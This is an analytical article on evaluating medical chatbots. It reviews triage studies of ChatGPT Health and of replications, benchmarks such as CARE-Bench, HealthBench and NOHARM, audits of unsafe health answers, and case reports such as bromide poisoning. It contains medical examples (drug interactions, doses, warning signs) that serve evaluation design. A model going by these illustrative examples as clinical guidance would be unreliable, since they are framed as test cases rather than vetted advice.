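ChatGPT Health can also show a banner that links to 988, the US suicide and crisis line. In one vignette about suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 variants without test results and in none of the 16 that included normal results. A reviewer called this possibly the most serious failure in the study but noted that it came from a single case, so the researchers added five more scenarios.

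Across the resulting 14 vignettes, the banner appeared in 41 of 224 answers. It appeared at least once for four vignettes and never for the other ten. Patients who had thought of a method got it in 16 of 96 answers. Patients with active suicidal thoughts but no method got it in 23 of 96, and all 23 came from one scenario. The patient with only passive thoughts of death, the least severe case, got it in 2 of 32. These counts are too uneven to support the claim by the senior author, Girish Nadkarni, in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". The researchers told the reviewer that they had found no systematic relationship between the banner and severity.

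A banner that appears erratically is a serious fault, but it has to be scored separately from the chatbot's advice. In *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds*, Pulse reported to British doctors that the chatbot frequently fails to detect suicidal thoughts. The study measured whether a banner appeared, but a chatbot can recognise the danger in its text without showing one. In the two psychiatric scenarios with a single correct urgency level, one of which involved suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT Health's advice was not urgent enough in only 1 of 64 answers.

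### What the reviewers and OpenAI objected to

One reviewer wrote that the prompts did not resemble a real patient's message and suggested letting the chatbot answer freely, then sorting its answers into levels. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the single-letter answers because these give reproducible results, but acknowledged in the paper that open conversation might produce more hedged advice. They had not tried any other wording. At another reviewer's request, they removed "consumer-facing artificial intelligence" from the title because they had tested only one product.

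They had also asked for a confidence percentage, but it was of little use. It averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and it did not predict which answers to the same vignette were right. The psychiatric test by Weilnhammer and colleagues had a similar problem, because 96% of its confidence ratings were "high".

The chatbot's error rate with real users could be higher or lower than the rate the researchers measured with vignettes. They argue that their rate is probably a lower bound, because the vignettes were complete and orderly while real users leave things out. This assumes the chatbot has to work with whatever the user types first, but in practice it can ask for what is missing.

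OpenAI made the same point in its reply. A spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company said it built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which users answer follow-up questions. This is a good reason not to read the 52% as a failure rate among users, but it doesn't explain the ketoacidosis misses, because the chatbot already had the decisive test results. Neither outlet reports that OpenAI gave a miss rate for real conversations, which would have been a much stronger reply.

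### The same four vignettes in other formats

Fraile Navarro and colleagues, whose objection to the confidence score came up earlier, tested six models on the plain variants of the study's 60 vignettes. The models were from the generation of GPT-5.3 Instant, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and newer versions have since replaced them. The researchers also rewrote each vignette as a message a patient might send, with the same facts, and had a physician check the rewrites.

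| Format | Right level, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, 4 emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, one letter | 82% | 17% |
| Original wording without the rules, free text | 81% | 35% |
| Patient's wording, free text | 79% | 50% |
| Patient's wording, one letter | 84% | 21% |

The share of right answers across all 60 vignettes varied by less than six percentage points, but the highest rate of under-triage for the emergencies was three times the lowest. The 50% is close to the original 52% but comes from different answers, so it does not confirm the original result. In the free-text answers that the judges scored as misses, the advice always amounted to C. When ketoacidosis was described by symptoms alone, the models suspected the right disease and told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the values were high or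 could not be checked. The judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions. Since the scale has no level for "today", they often recorded this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours".

When the same models had to answer the same message with one letter, they chose the emergency department every time, except for the asthma attack without test results. They rarely chose the emergency department for that case in any format, and ChatGPT Health had missed it in 15 of 16 answers.

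The replication can't show that ChatGPT Health is safer than the original study suggests, because it did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable to the researchers in Australia. They used the models through the developers' programming interfaces, without the product's own instructions and settings. The 17% also can't be compared directly with the 52%, which covers all 16 variants, while the replication used only the four plain ones. In the original study, ChatGPT Health missed one of those four.

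The replication doesn't show that the one-letter format caused ChatGPT Health's misses. With the original prompt, including its rules, the six models missed only 17%. If the format alone were responsible, they should have done about as badly as ChatGPT Health. A weaker underlying model, the product's settings or the extra variants could explain the difference. The replication also doesn't isolate the effect of scoring, because the models wrote a new answer for each format and may have changed their advice as well as its form.

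The first version of the replication, from March 2026, made a much stronger claim in its title, *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*. It used 17 scenarios written by language models. In the asthma scenario, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in 10 of 75 answers when they had to choose a letter and in all 75 when they could write freely. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

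On the original study's vignettes, the effect reversed, and free-text answers produced more recorded misses than letter answers did. Fraile Navarro and colleagues then withdrew the general claim that natural interaction rescues performance. Their paper's new title says that format, "not only model capability", shapes the measured failure. They deserve credit for testing their own claim on better material and reporting that it failed.

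A companion study suggests that the direction of the effect depends on the model. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) ran the same patient messages through three small open models. Free text raised accuracy by 17 percentage points for Gemma 3 4B but lowered it by 10 points for Gemma 3 12B and by 7 for Qwen3-8B, though the last difference could easily be chance. Inside the models, information about whether the case was an emergency was equally easy to detect in both formats while the model processed the symptoms, but it was weaker at the point where the model had to produce a letter. This fits the idea that format affects how models choose an answer more than how they interpret the case, at least in small models.

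### Turning free text into an urgency level

Free text only moves the problem from the chatbot to the adjudicator, the person or model that converts an answer into a level. In the first version of the replication, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 were the adjudicators and agreed on 95% of answers. In the later test, the two adjudicators disagreed on 11.5%, and the disagreements were concentrated in cases where they affected the result. For ketoacidosis without test results, in the original wording but without the rules, one adjudicator counted one of six answers as emergency advice and the other counted five. The miss rate for that vignette is therefore 83% or 17%, depending on the adjudicator.

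A physician then read a small sample that deliberately included many difficult answers. On every contested answer the physician reread, their reading matched at least one adjudicator's. But the level they would have chosen fell within the study's accepted range for fewer than half of these vignettes, so some of the recorded errors are disagreements between doctors. The physician rated 20 of the 23 sampled answers as safe, but the sample is too small to show much about safety in general.

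Language models can also be harsher judges than clinicians. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) tested two patient-facing triage tools, one running on GPT-5.2 and the other mostly on GPT-4o. Its model judges rated both tools lower than clinicians did, and their agreement with the clinicians was limited. For one of the tools, agreement improved when the judges also received reference answers written by clinicians.

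Even simple software can introduce errors. In another experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues used a program to extract the urgency level from each answer. An early version mishandled formatting marks in the text and recorded over-triage that had not happened. They found and fixed the fault, but a tester who looked only at the final scores would probably have blamed the models.

Conditional advice is the most common difficulty. A keyword search of the 720 free-text answers to the patients' messages suggests that 60% made more urgent care depend on something the model did not know, such as a glucose reading, and that 37% asked the patient at least one question. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues tried a fifth category, "deferred", for answers that leave the level open until the patient supplies more information. This category keeps adjudicators from inventing a level, but it doesn't show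 whether the advice would have worked.

A tester can score a conditional answer by applying its condition to the patient. For example, one answer sends the patient to the emergency department if glucose is above 250, and in the version of the ketoacidosis vignette with test results, glucose is 320. A patient who has a glucose meter and follows this advice would go to hospital, so the answer should count as emergency advice for that patient. For a patient without a meter, the tester has to check whether the answer says what to do if glucose can't be measured. The fact sheet described earlier can contain the values needed to apply these conditions. The report should still give the share of conditional answers separately, because a frightened or confused user may not manage the check.

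### Whether the system asks before it advises

A test that doesn't let a chatbot ask questions can't measure whether it asks them when it should. CARE-Bench, the benchmark by Hua and colleagues, has the chatbot choose between asking a question and recommending self-care, a non-urgent appointment or urgent care. Each case presents the patient's story in one to three stages, and the correct action can change as information is added. In one case, a patient first reports abdominal pain from a couple of weeks ago, frequent urination and continuing back pain. At the second stage, the patient adds that a clinic found blood in their urine and that they nearly faint when they stand up, and the correct action becomes urgent care.

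The 11 models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which newer versions have since replaced. The main test covered 269 stages from 123 cases. Asking was correct at 74 of them, which gives 814 answers across the models. The models asked in 19.0% of these answers with no instruction and in 33.5% with the short safety instruction mentioned earlier. The most common mistake, in 42% of the answers given with the instruction, was to recommend a non-urgent appointment before finding out enough.

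GPT-5.5 assigned each answer to a single action, so an answer that recommended an appointment and then asked two questions could count as an appointment. The 33.5% is therefore not the share of answers that contained a question. Hua and colleagues consider this way of classifying answers right, because a user who has already received advice may stop reading or replying. But the physician who audited the replication accepted a mixture of advice and conditions as appropriate in the emergency answers sampled. In a possible emergency, telling the patient to be seen today while also asking about glucose is surely better than only asking. For a vague complaint, such as the dizziness described earlier, a short question should come first.

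Scoring only the last stage of each case would have given a much better result. On the 62 cases in the public part of the test, the instructed models averaged 58% accuracy over all stages and 74% at the last stage. They got every stage of a case right only 35% of the time. Part of the gap arises because asking a question is rarely the right response at the last stage. By contrast, *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) scored models at five points in a conversation between a nurse and a patient, and found that what patients said after their main complaint did not make the models' triage more accurate. The two results are compatible because CARE-Bench's later stages often contain a fact chosen to settle the decision, whereas many facts in a real conversation do not help settle it.

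The labels are the weakest part of CARE-Bench. Hua and colleagues started from online medical questions, mock consultations and patient messages with follow-up questions written by clinicians. GPT-5.5 rewrote each source as a staged conversation, drafted the correct action, then reviewed and revised its draft. A doctoral candidate in public health screened the cases flagged in that review, and a medical trainee looked at those that required clinical judgment. No panel of experienced physicians labelled the stages independently.

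Only 98 of the 269 labels in the main test come directly from what the source clinician recommended. Of the 74 labels for stages where asking was correct, only one does. The other 73 rest on the judgment that a fact needed for the decision was missing, in many cases because GPT-5.5 had split one message into two. A different reviewer might have thought that some of these first messages already justified an appointment. The models would then have scored higher, since their most common error was recommending an appointment too soon.

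Staging the cases also makes it predictable when a program should ask a question. In the full set of 500 cases, 281 of the 286 stages that call for a question are first messages. A program that answered every first message with a question would get 98% of these stages right without understanding any of them, but it would also question 24 patients who needed urgent care immediately. A score for asking therefore needs to be reported with the numbers of unnecessary questions and delayed emergencies.

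GPT-5.5 wrote the cases, classified the answers and took the test. This could have favoured it, but there is no sign that it did, as it came eighth in accuracy. Two human reviewers checked 120 of the classifications; one agreed with 95% of them and the other with 85%. Hua and colleagues also cut answers off at 300 tokens, or about 225 words. Chatbots often put their questions last, so the limit may have removed some questions, although it affected at most 4% of the instructed answers. These models probably do often give advice too early, but the figure of 33.5% could change considerably if the answers were labelled differently.

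CARE-Bench also doesn't test a real exchange. It gives the model the patient's next message whatever the model asked, so a good question brings no benefit. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call for tests in which the model can ask questions and gets scripted answers. Such a test can score whether the model asked for the deciding fact, which level it finally recommended, and the turn at which urgent advice appeared. It also needs emergencies that are obvious from the first message and patients who can't answer the questions, as suggested earlier for testing interviews.

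### A checklist for a headline triage figure

1. Find the number of different patients behind the percentage, not just the number of answers.
2. Recalculate the figure without the condition that contributes most errors. If it changes greatly, report the conditions separately.
3. Check what the percentage is a share of. Pulse wrote that ChatGPT Health had under-triaged more than half the cases it received. The true share was 46 of 960 answers, or about 5%, because most vignettes were not emergencies.
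4. Check how far each wrong answer was from the right one. Pulse also wrote that the chatbot had suggested staying at home or booking a routine appointment in some emergencies, when all 33 missed answers said to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.
5. Do the same for over-triage. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) reported that 64.8% of people without a serious problem were told to seek immediate care, but the figure includes any advice to see a doctor. Healthcare Brew wrote that the chatbot sent nobody without an emergency to the emergency room. Yet for patients who needed a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, 35 of 160 answers were too urgent, and the only more urgent option was the emergency room.
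6. Read the full prompt. Look for a ban on questions, a forced choice and missing levels such as "today", and ask whether the researchers tried a second format.
7. If the system answered in free text, find out who converted the answers into levels, how often two adjudicators agreed on the emergencies, and what they did with conditional advice.
8. Look at the reference answers for the cases that produced the errors, and ask whether a second group of doctors would have accepted the system's advice.
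9. Note the product, the model and the dates of the test, and whether the researchers used the consumer product or a programming interface.

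## Judging treatment and self-care advice for harm

A chatbot that gets the disease and the urgency right can still recommend a treatment that is unsafe for the particular user. Age, pregnancy, an allergy, kidney disease or another medicine can change which treatment is safe, and users often don't mention them. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from chatbots of late 2024. Gemini suggested potassium-rich foods to lower blood pressure, which can cause cardiac arrest in someone whose kidneys clear potassium poorly. GPT-4o suggested water for a constipated baby, which can be fatal in the first six months. It also described the signs of heartburn in a way that could falsely reassure someone having a heart attack. Gemini's advice after a miscarriage left out the symptoms that call for emergency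 care.

### Ibuprofen for a man on a blood thinner

Suppose a 71-year-old man tells a chatbot that his knee has ached for months, mostly on the stairs, and asks what he can take. The chatbot correctly suggests osteoarthritis and recommends 400 mg of ibuprofen three times a day for a week. That is a normal dose, but he also takes apixaban, a blood thinner, for an irregular heartbeat, and he doesn't mention it because he thinks of it as his heart pill. Both drugs impair clotting, in different ways, and ibuprofen can also damage the stomach lining, so taking them together makes a serious bleed more likely.

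Before naming any painkiller, the chatbot had to ask which other medicines the patient takes, including those he buys without a prescription. If it asks only whether he takes a blood thinner, he may say no because he doesn't know that apixaban is one. If he names apixaban, the chatbot should ask whether he has fallen and whether the knee has suddenly swollen, since people on blood thinners can bleed into a joint and then need care the same day. Before suggesting ibuprofen, it should also ask about stomach ulcers, kidney disease, heart failure and asthma triggered by painkillers, and it should ask a younger woman about pregnancy.

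Paracetamol is usually safer for him, but the chatbot should still check whether he has liver disease or is taking cold remedies that contain paracetamol. It should also tell him to get help at once if he passes black stools, vomits blood or hits his head.

Some chatbots would skip the questions and add a warning such as "avoid ibuprofen if you take blood thinners". This is quicker than asking and better than no warning, but the man may not realise that it applies to him. A tester can list apixaban on the case's fact sheet and have the inputter reveal it only if the chatbot asks about medicines. In a second version, the man answers "no" when asked about blood thinners but names apixaban when asked what tablets he takes.

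### Grading an answer for harm

The ibuprofen recommendation is an error of commission, meaning harmful advice, while leaving out the warning about black stools is an error of omission. To count omissions, graders need a list of what an adequate answer contains, fixed before the test. Graders will count more omissions with a longer list, so a report should include the list it used.

Graders then judge how severe the harm would be and how likely it is. Suppose a chatbot advises people with knee pain to take ibuprofen for a week. Suppose also that 2 in 100 of them take a blood thinner, and that the ibuprofen would cause a serious bleed in 1 in 200 of those who do (both figures are invented). If 10,000 people followed the advice, about one would have a serious bleed. A grader who considers only severity would rate this advice the same as advice that causes a serious bleed in one person in ten,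 while a grader who pictures an average user might not notice the danger.

It is better to grade each answer for a specified patient, because otherwise graders have to imagine one. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 physicians' judgments of chatbot answers. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the question more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference.

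Several clinicians should grade each answer independently, without knowing which system wrote it. Hiding the source works reasonably well when comparing chatbots with each other, but often fails when comparing a chatbot with a doctor. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a comparison of ChatGPT with physicians on drug-therapy questions, three groups of evaluators each recognised at least 69 of 70 chatbot answers as AI-written. Length alone was a strong clue, since the median answer was 186 words for the chatbot and 77 for the physicians.

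Agreement between graders depends on their training and on the question they are asked. In *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, Gu, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four doctors and a nurse practise on 25 answers before grading 300 others as safe or unsafe. Their kappa was 0.87 before they discussed their differences. By contrast, in *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026), pairs of clinical reviewers agreed on only 69% of cases when judging whether an error would change a patient's diagnosis or care.

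The report should give the rate of unsafe advice per answer and per conversation. If 5% of answers are unsafe and a conversation has six answers, about 26% of conversations contain an unsafe answer if the errors are independent, and fewer if they cluster. But a later answer can correct an earlier one. If the chatbot unsafely recommends ibuprofen in its second answer and withdraws the recommendation in its fourth, the user leaves with safe advice, provided they read that far. A tester should count both the conversations that contained unsafe advice at any point and those that ended with it uncorrected.

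### HealthBench and the errors its criteria miss

Developers often replace the clinicians with a model that checks each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria. The best-known benchmark of this kind is OpenAI's HealthBench. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), the benchmark contains 5,000 health conversations, with criteria that OpenAI developed with 262 physicians from 60 countries. Each criterion adds points for content that should be in the answer or subtracts them for content that shouldn't. A grader model, GPT-4.1, checks whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the maximum possible.

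Suppose the rubric for the knee question has four positive criteria: asking about other medicines (8 points), naming the signs of bleeding (5), explaining osteoarthritis (4) and suggesting exercise (3). A fifth criterion subtracts 9 points for recommending ibuprofen without checking for blood thinners. An answer that recommends ibuprofen without asking about other medicines, but meets the other three positive criteria, scores (5 + 4 + 3 − 9) ÷ 20, or 15%. If the physicians had not thought of the fifth criterion, the same answer would score 60%.

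Draelos and colleagues object that HealthBench penalises unsafe advice only if a physician anticipated it, even though there are endless ways to give bad advice. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench's criteria to Google's AI Overviews, and 30% of the 41,180 criteria described content to avoid.

Farrow and colleagues tested whether scoring rubrics catch errors in health advice. They had OpenAI's o3 answer questions from HealthBench and two similar benchmarks, then had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite insert one error into each answer, such as a wrong dose, a missed contraindication or false reassurance. The original and altered answers often received the same rubric score, in one example despite a hundredfold overdose. The rubrics were best at detecting errors when a criterion checked the specific fact that was wrong. The experiment shows that rubrics can miss serious errors, but it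 doesn't show how often current models make them. Clinical reviewers also judged that about a fifth of the planted errors would not have changed the patient's diagnosis or care.

The grader model is a smaller problem. GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another, but physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the judgments. They disagreed more often on whether an answer asked for enough context (30%) and on emergency referrals (26%), both very important for a symptom checker. Scores also depend on the grader. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that Gemma-4-31B agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another but was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for a single conversation.

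Companies now often report HealthBench Professional, which uses clinicians' own chats with AI and adjusts scores for answer length. Vellum, an AI software company, lists scores of 63.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 60.9% for Claude Fable 5, 60.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 56.6% for Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmarks, warns that OpenAI's score for GPT-5.6 Sol is not comparable with the HealthBench scores Anthropic publishes, so small gaps between the two companies' models mean little. Answers also lose points for leaving out useful but inessential detail, so a score of 63% doesn't imply that 37% of the advice is harmful.

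Other benchmarks try to fix particular weaknesses. *GAPS* (2025) argues that physicians weighted HealthBench's criteria without a stated rationale, and derives its own criteria from clinical guidelines. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) uses a panel of models to grade harm directly. This is cheaper than using physicians, but the models can all miss the same kind of harm.

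### NOHARM and the harm of leaving something out

NOHARM, a benchmark from Stanford, Harvard and other institutions, is built on physicians' ratings of actions a doctor could take in each case. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (*First, do NOHARM*, 2025) selected 100 questions that doctors had sent electronically to specialists and altered details to protect patients' privacy. Eight LLMs proposed good and bad actions for each case, and physicians narrowed these to 4,249 actions in total. Three physicians then independently rated every action from 1 to 9.

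| Rating | Meaning | Harm if the model gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 8, 7 | Should be recommended | Severe, moderate or mild harm of omission |
| 6, 5, 4 | Uncertain | None counted |
| 3, 2, 1 | Should not be recommended | Mild, moderate or severe harm of commission |

Wu and colleagues report that the physicians agreed on 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions. But they counted ratings of 7, 8 and 9 as agreeing with each other, even though these stand for mild, moderate and severe harm. To compensate, they classed an error as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

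The share of cases containing an error with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across 20 LLMs and four clinical tools that search medical literature. The clinical tools did best. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which checking only for dangerous statements would have missed.

Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, take these results as a warning to the public, citing 8.9% for the best general model, GPT-5.5, and 24.5% for the worst, Llama 4 Maverick. However, these percentages do not show how often a member of the public gets dangerous advice. The questions came from doctors who were puzzled enough to consult a specialist. The automatic grader often counted an action as omitted when the answer only implied it. A case also counted as severe after a single such error, on the assumption that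 someone would follow the answer as a complete plan. Wu and colleagues themselves say the rates should not be read as rates of real clinical events.

NOHARM also combines all errors into one score, which counts a moderate error 8 times and a severe error 24 times as much as a mild one. Wu and colleagues chose these weights because they kept the ranking of models stable. The weights don't estimate how much worse a severe harm is, so a tester who cares about patients' outcomes should look at severe errors separately.

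A single score can also hide which kind of error a system makes. *IatroBench* (2026) scores omission and commission separately and found that the two scores rank models differently. GPT-5.2 had the lowest commission score of the six models listed. One possible explanation is that developers train models to avoid harmful statements but not unhelpful omissions, though the benchmark did not test this directly.

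### How often answers to patients' questions are unsafe

The benchmarks above are weak evidence of the advice laypeople receive. NOHARM and HealthBench Professional use doctors' questions, and HealthBench mixes lay and professional users in conversations that are mostly synthetic. Draelos and colleagues instead used 222 questions based on common web searches, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?". Gu and colleagues wrote 60 questions in the style of patients with painful nerve damage from diabetes. A third study, *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, covered injuries to the cartilage and ligaments of the wrist. An audit by Tiller and colleagues in *BMJ Open* (2026) was the most widely reported, and HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) summarises it.

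| Study | Chatbots | Answers | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draelos and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 (a few answers from 3.0); late 2024 | 888 | Could harm someone who acted on it | 5% to 13%, by chatbot |
| Tiller and colleagues | ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI, DeepSeek; February 2025 | 250 | "Highly problematic" | 19.6% |
| Gu and colleagues | ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek, Doubao; July 2026 | 300 | Specific, plausible route to harm | 9.3% |
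| Wrist injuries | ChatGPT 5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Copilot, Perplexity | 44 | Potentially harmful advice | 0% |

Draelos and colleagues also report the share of "problematic" answers, which was much larger, ranging from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama. An answer was problematic if it fell below what a board-certified physician would write, for example because it was confusing or left out an important question. Missing questions were the most common fault. The study's main weakness is that only one physician graded the answers to each patient question, so it is unknown how often a second would have disagreed. All of these models are long out of date, yet *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial published in March, cited what appears to be the same study as recent evidence about Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Llama.

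The study by Gu and colleagues is the best guide to recent consumer chatbots, but it covers only one condition. Graders counted vagueness or a factual error as unsafe only if they could identify how it might lead to harm. Of the 28 unsafe answers, 10 were minor, 12 moderate and 6 major. One major case advised soaking a numb foot in warm water, which can scald a person who can't feel the heat. Unsafe answers ranged from 3 of 60 for ChatGPT to 9 of 60 for Doubao, but the 95% intervals (2% to 14% and 8% to 26%) overlap, and the researchers found no significant difference between the chatbots. They excluded some requests for individual doses and emergency advice, and they asked each question only once, with no follow-ups.

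The similar rates in 2024 and 2026 don't show that chatbots failed to improve, because the questions and definitions differ. The zero rate for wrist injuries is weak evidence of safety, because with only 44 answers the true rate could be as high as 7%. Eight of those answers also contained something inaccurate or misleading.

### Questions designed to mislead

Tiller and colleagues chose cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance as topics because misinformation about them is common. They wrote their prompts to push chatbots towards bad advice. The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* gives as examples whether 5G causes cancer and how much raw milk to drink for its health benefits. The raw milk question assumes that raw milk is healthy, so a chatbot has to reject the premise to answer safely.

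News reports lost much of this context. TagTeam's headline, *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing*, changed "problematic" to "wrong". 49.6% of answers were problematic, but 30% were only "somewhat" so. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* defines a problematic answer as one that could plausibly lead a layperson to ineffective treatment or to harm if followed without professional guidance. An answer that recommends a useless but harmless supplement would meet that definition.

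The two pages also differ on what Grok's 58% figure measures. BMJ Group gives it as the share of Grok's answers that were highly problematic, and TagTeam gives it as the share that were problematic at all. TagTeam's version fits better, because 29 highly problematic answers from Grok would leave only 20 for the other four chatbots combined, but the study found no significant overall difference in quality between the five.

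Tiller and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts may have overstated the problem. They did not ask neutral versions of the same questions, so the size of any overstatement is unknown. Open-ended prompts accounted for 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers, which suggests that wording matters a good deal, though open questions also give a chatbot more room for error. A tester can measure the effect of leading wording by pairing each leading question with a neutral one, such as "Is raw milk safe to drink?". Leading questions belong in a safety test because real users ask them, but testers should report their results separately or weight them by how often people ask such questions.

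### A man who replaced salt with bromide

Single cases show what can happen outside a test. A 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet consulted ChatGPT, then ate sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months. He arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and soon began to hallucinate (Illingworth, 2026, *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*). His bromide level was 1,700 mg per litre, when the normal maximum is 7.3. He spent three weeks in hospital.

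The physicians who treated the man published his case in 2025, but they never saw his conversation with the chatbot. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning. His account is therefore plausible, but their test doesn't show what the chatbot told him or whether he had said he meant to eat the substitute. That detail matters because bromide is a reasonable substitute for chloride in some cleaning products. When Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots in October 2026, none repeated the mistake.

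Draelos and colleagues mention another case, in which ChatGPT falsely reassured an elderly man during a transient ischaemic attack, which delayed his care. Such an attack is a brief blockage of blood flow to the brain that often precedes a stroke. They also list people whom ChatGPT reportedly helped, including a man it sent to hospital with dangerous muscle breakdown. Most such stories come from news outlets and social media.

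A case report can show that a type of harm is possible and give testers a new case to try, but it can't show how often the harm occurs, because nobody knows how many similar conversations ended well or badly. Dramatic cases are more likely to reach a journal or, as with the lawsuits against chatbot makers, a court. Ordinary ones may go unnoticed, since few doctors look through a patient's chat history after a bleed or a late diagnosis. ChatGPT has so many users that even rare errors produce many cases. If one in a million of the 300 million people who ask it health questions each week followed dangerous advice from it, there would be 300 cases a week.

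### Harm rates for doctors and for doing nothing

Defenders of chatbots argue that a harm rate means little without a comparison, since doctors make mistakes, web searches turn up nonsense, and people who get no advice may neglect a serious illness. Wu and colleagues made such a comparison by scoring an imaginary adviser that recommends nothing. It had potential for severe harm in 37% of the NOHARM cases, more than any model they tested. This result is a good argument for using an LLM when a specialist is unavailable. It applies less well to someone at home with a cold or a sore knee, for whom doing nothing is often safe and the wrong medicine is the main risk.

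Comparisons with doctors give mixed results. In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, graders judged 9.8% of experts' answers about weight-loss surgery potentially harmful or misleading, compared with about 2.7% of answers from chatbots that included ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Physicians did better in the drug-therapy comparison. Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 generalist physicians wrote plans for the NOHARM cases. Those with access to GPT-5.4 scored higher than those limited to web searches and reference works, but lower than leading models alone. But the scoring rewards writing down every step, so a doctor who doesn't write down routine follow-up loses points without necessarily putting the patient at risk.

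The objection applies to the decision whether to offer a chatbot at all, because users may be better off with an imperfect one than with what they would otherwise use. Draelos, Gu and Tiller and their colleagues graded only chatbots, so their rates can't show whether that is true. But the objection isn't a reason to leave an error that a developer can easily fix. If a chatbot recommends ibuprofen to everyone with a sore knee, having it ask about other medicines first would prevent some bleeds, whether or not doctors make the same mistake.

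A fair comparison would put the same patients' questions to the chatbot, family doctors and a search engine. Any source that can ask questions would have the same chance to ask about the patient's medicines. Graders would receive the answers in a common format and judge harm for the same specified patients, including what would happen if the patient did nothing. Even then, a doctor's written answer would understate the protection a patient has in practice, because a pharmacist may catch a dangerous combination before handing over a prescription, whereas nobody checks when a user takes ibuprofen they already have at home.

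## Testing with volunteers who act out a case

Clinicians can judge whether a chatbot's advice is safe, but not whether a worried person would understand and follow it. To test this, researchers give volunteers a written case, ask them to imagine the symptoms are their own, and score what they decide to do after consulting a symptom checker.

The best-known trial of this kind produced the fall from 95% to 35% mentioned at the start. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, a Cohere model that searches the web before it answers. Newer models have replaced all three. The control group could use whatever they normally used at home, mostly a search engine or a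 trusted website (usually the NHS's). Each person worked through up to two of ten cases, and the researchers collected 600 responses per group.

The cases ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed around the brain). Three doctors revised the cases until they agreed on the right action for each from a list of five: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the diseases that could explain each case, and their combined lists became the answer key. Each case also contained irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to decide what to mention. They then chose an action and named every condition they considered relevant.

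### Naming the condition and choosing the action

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | significantly more | no significant difference |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13), so the control group named one no more than about 48% of the time. The control group also named more of the serious conditions that the doctors had flagged.

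The groups did not differ significantly in the action they chose. Across all four groups, people chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. They tended to choose an action that wasn't urgent enough. Each comparison has a margin of error of about 5.6 percentage points, so a chatbot could still have improved or worsened these decisions slightly.

People named conditions better without these three chatbots, but they chose what to do about as well with a chatbot as with a web search, and that choice matters more for their safety. The claim on Bean and colleagues' project page that people are "better off not using chatbots" therefore holds only for naming conditions. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji, a specialist in diagnostic safety, cites this trial and the ChatGPT Health study when he advises patients not to use public LLMs for diagnosis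 or triage at all. The trial gives little reason to prefer a search engine for triage, since people using their usual sources also chose wrongly more than half the time.

### Where the correct answer got lost

GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations with participants, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. The average was 69%, 26 points lower than when the models received the whole case. The rate was at least another 34 points lower in participants' final answers.

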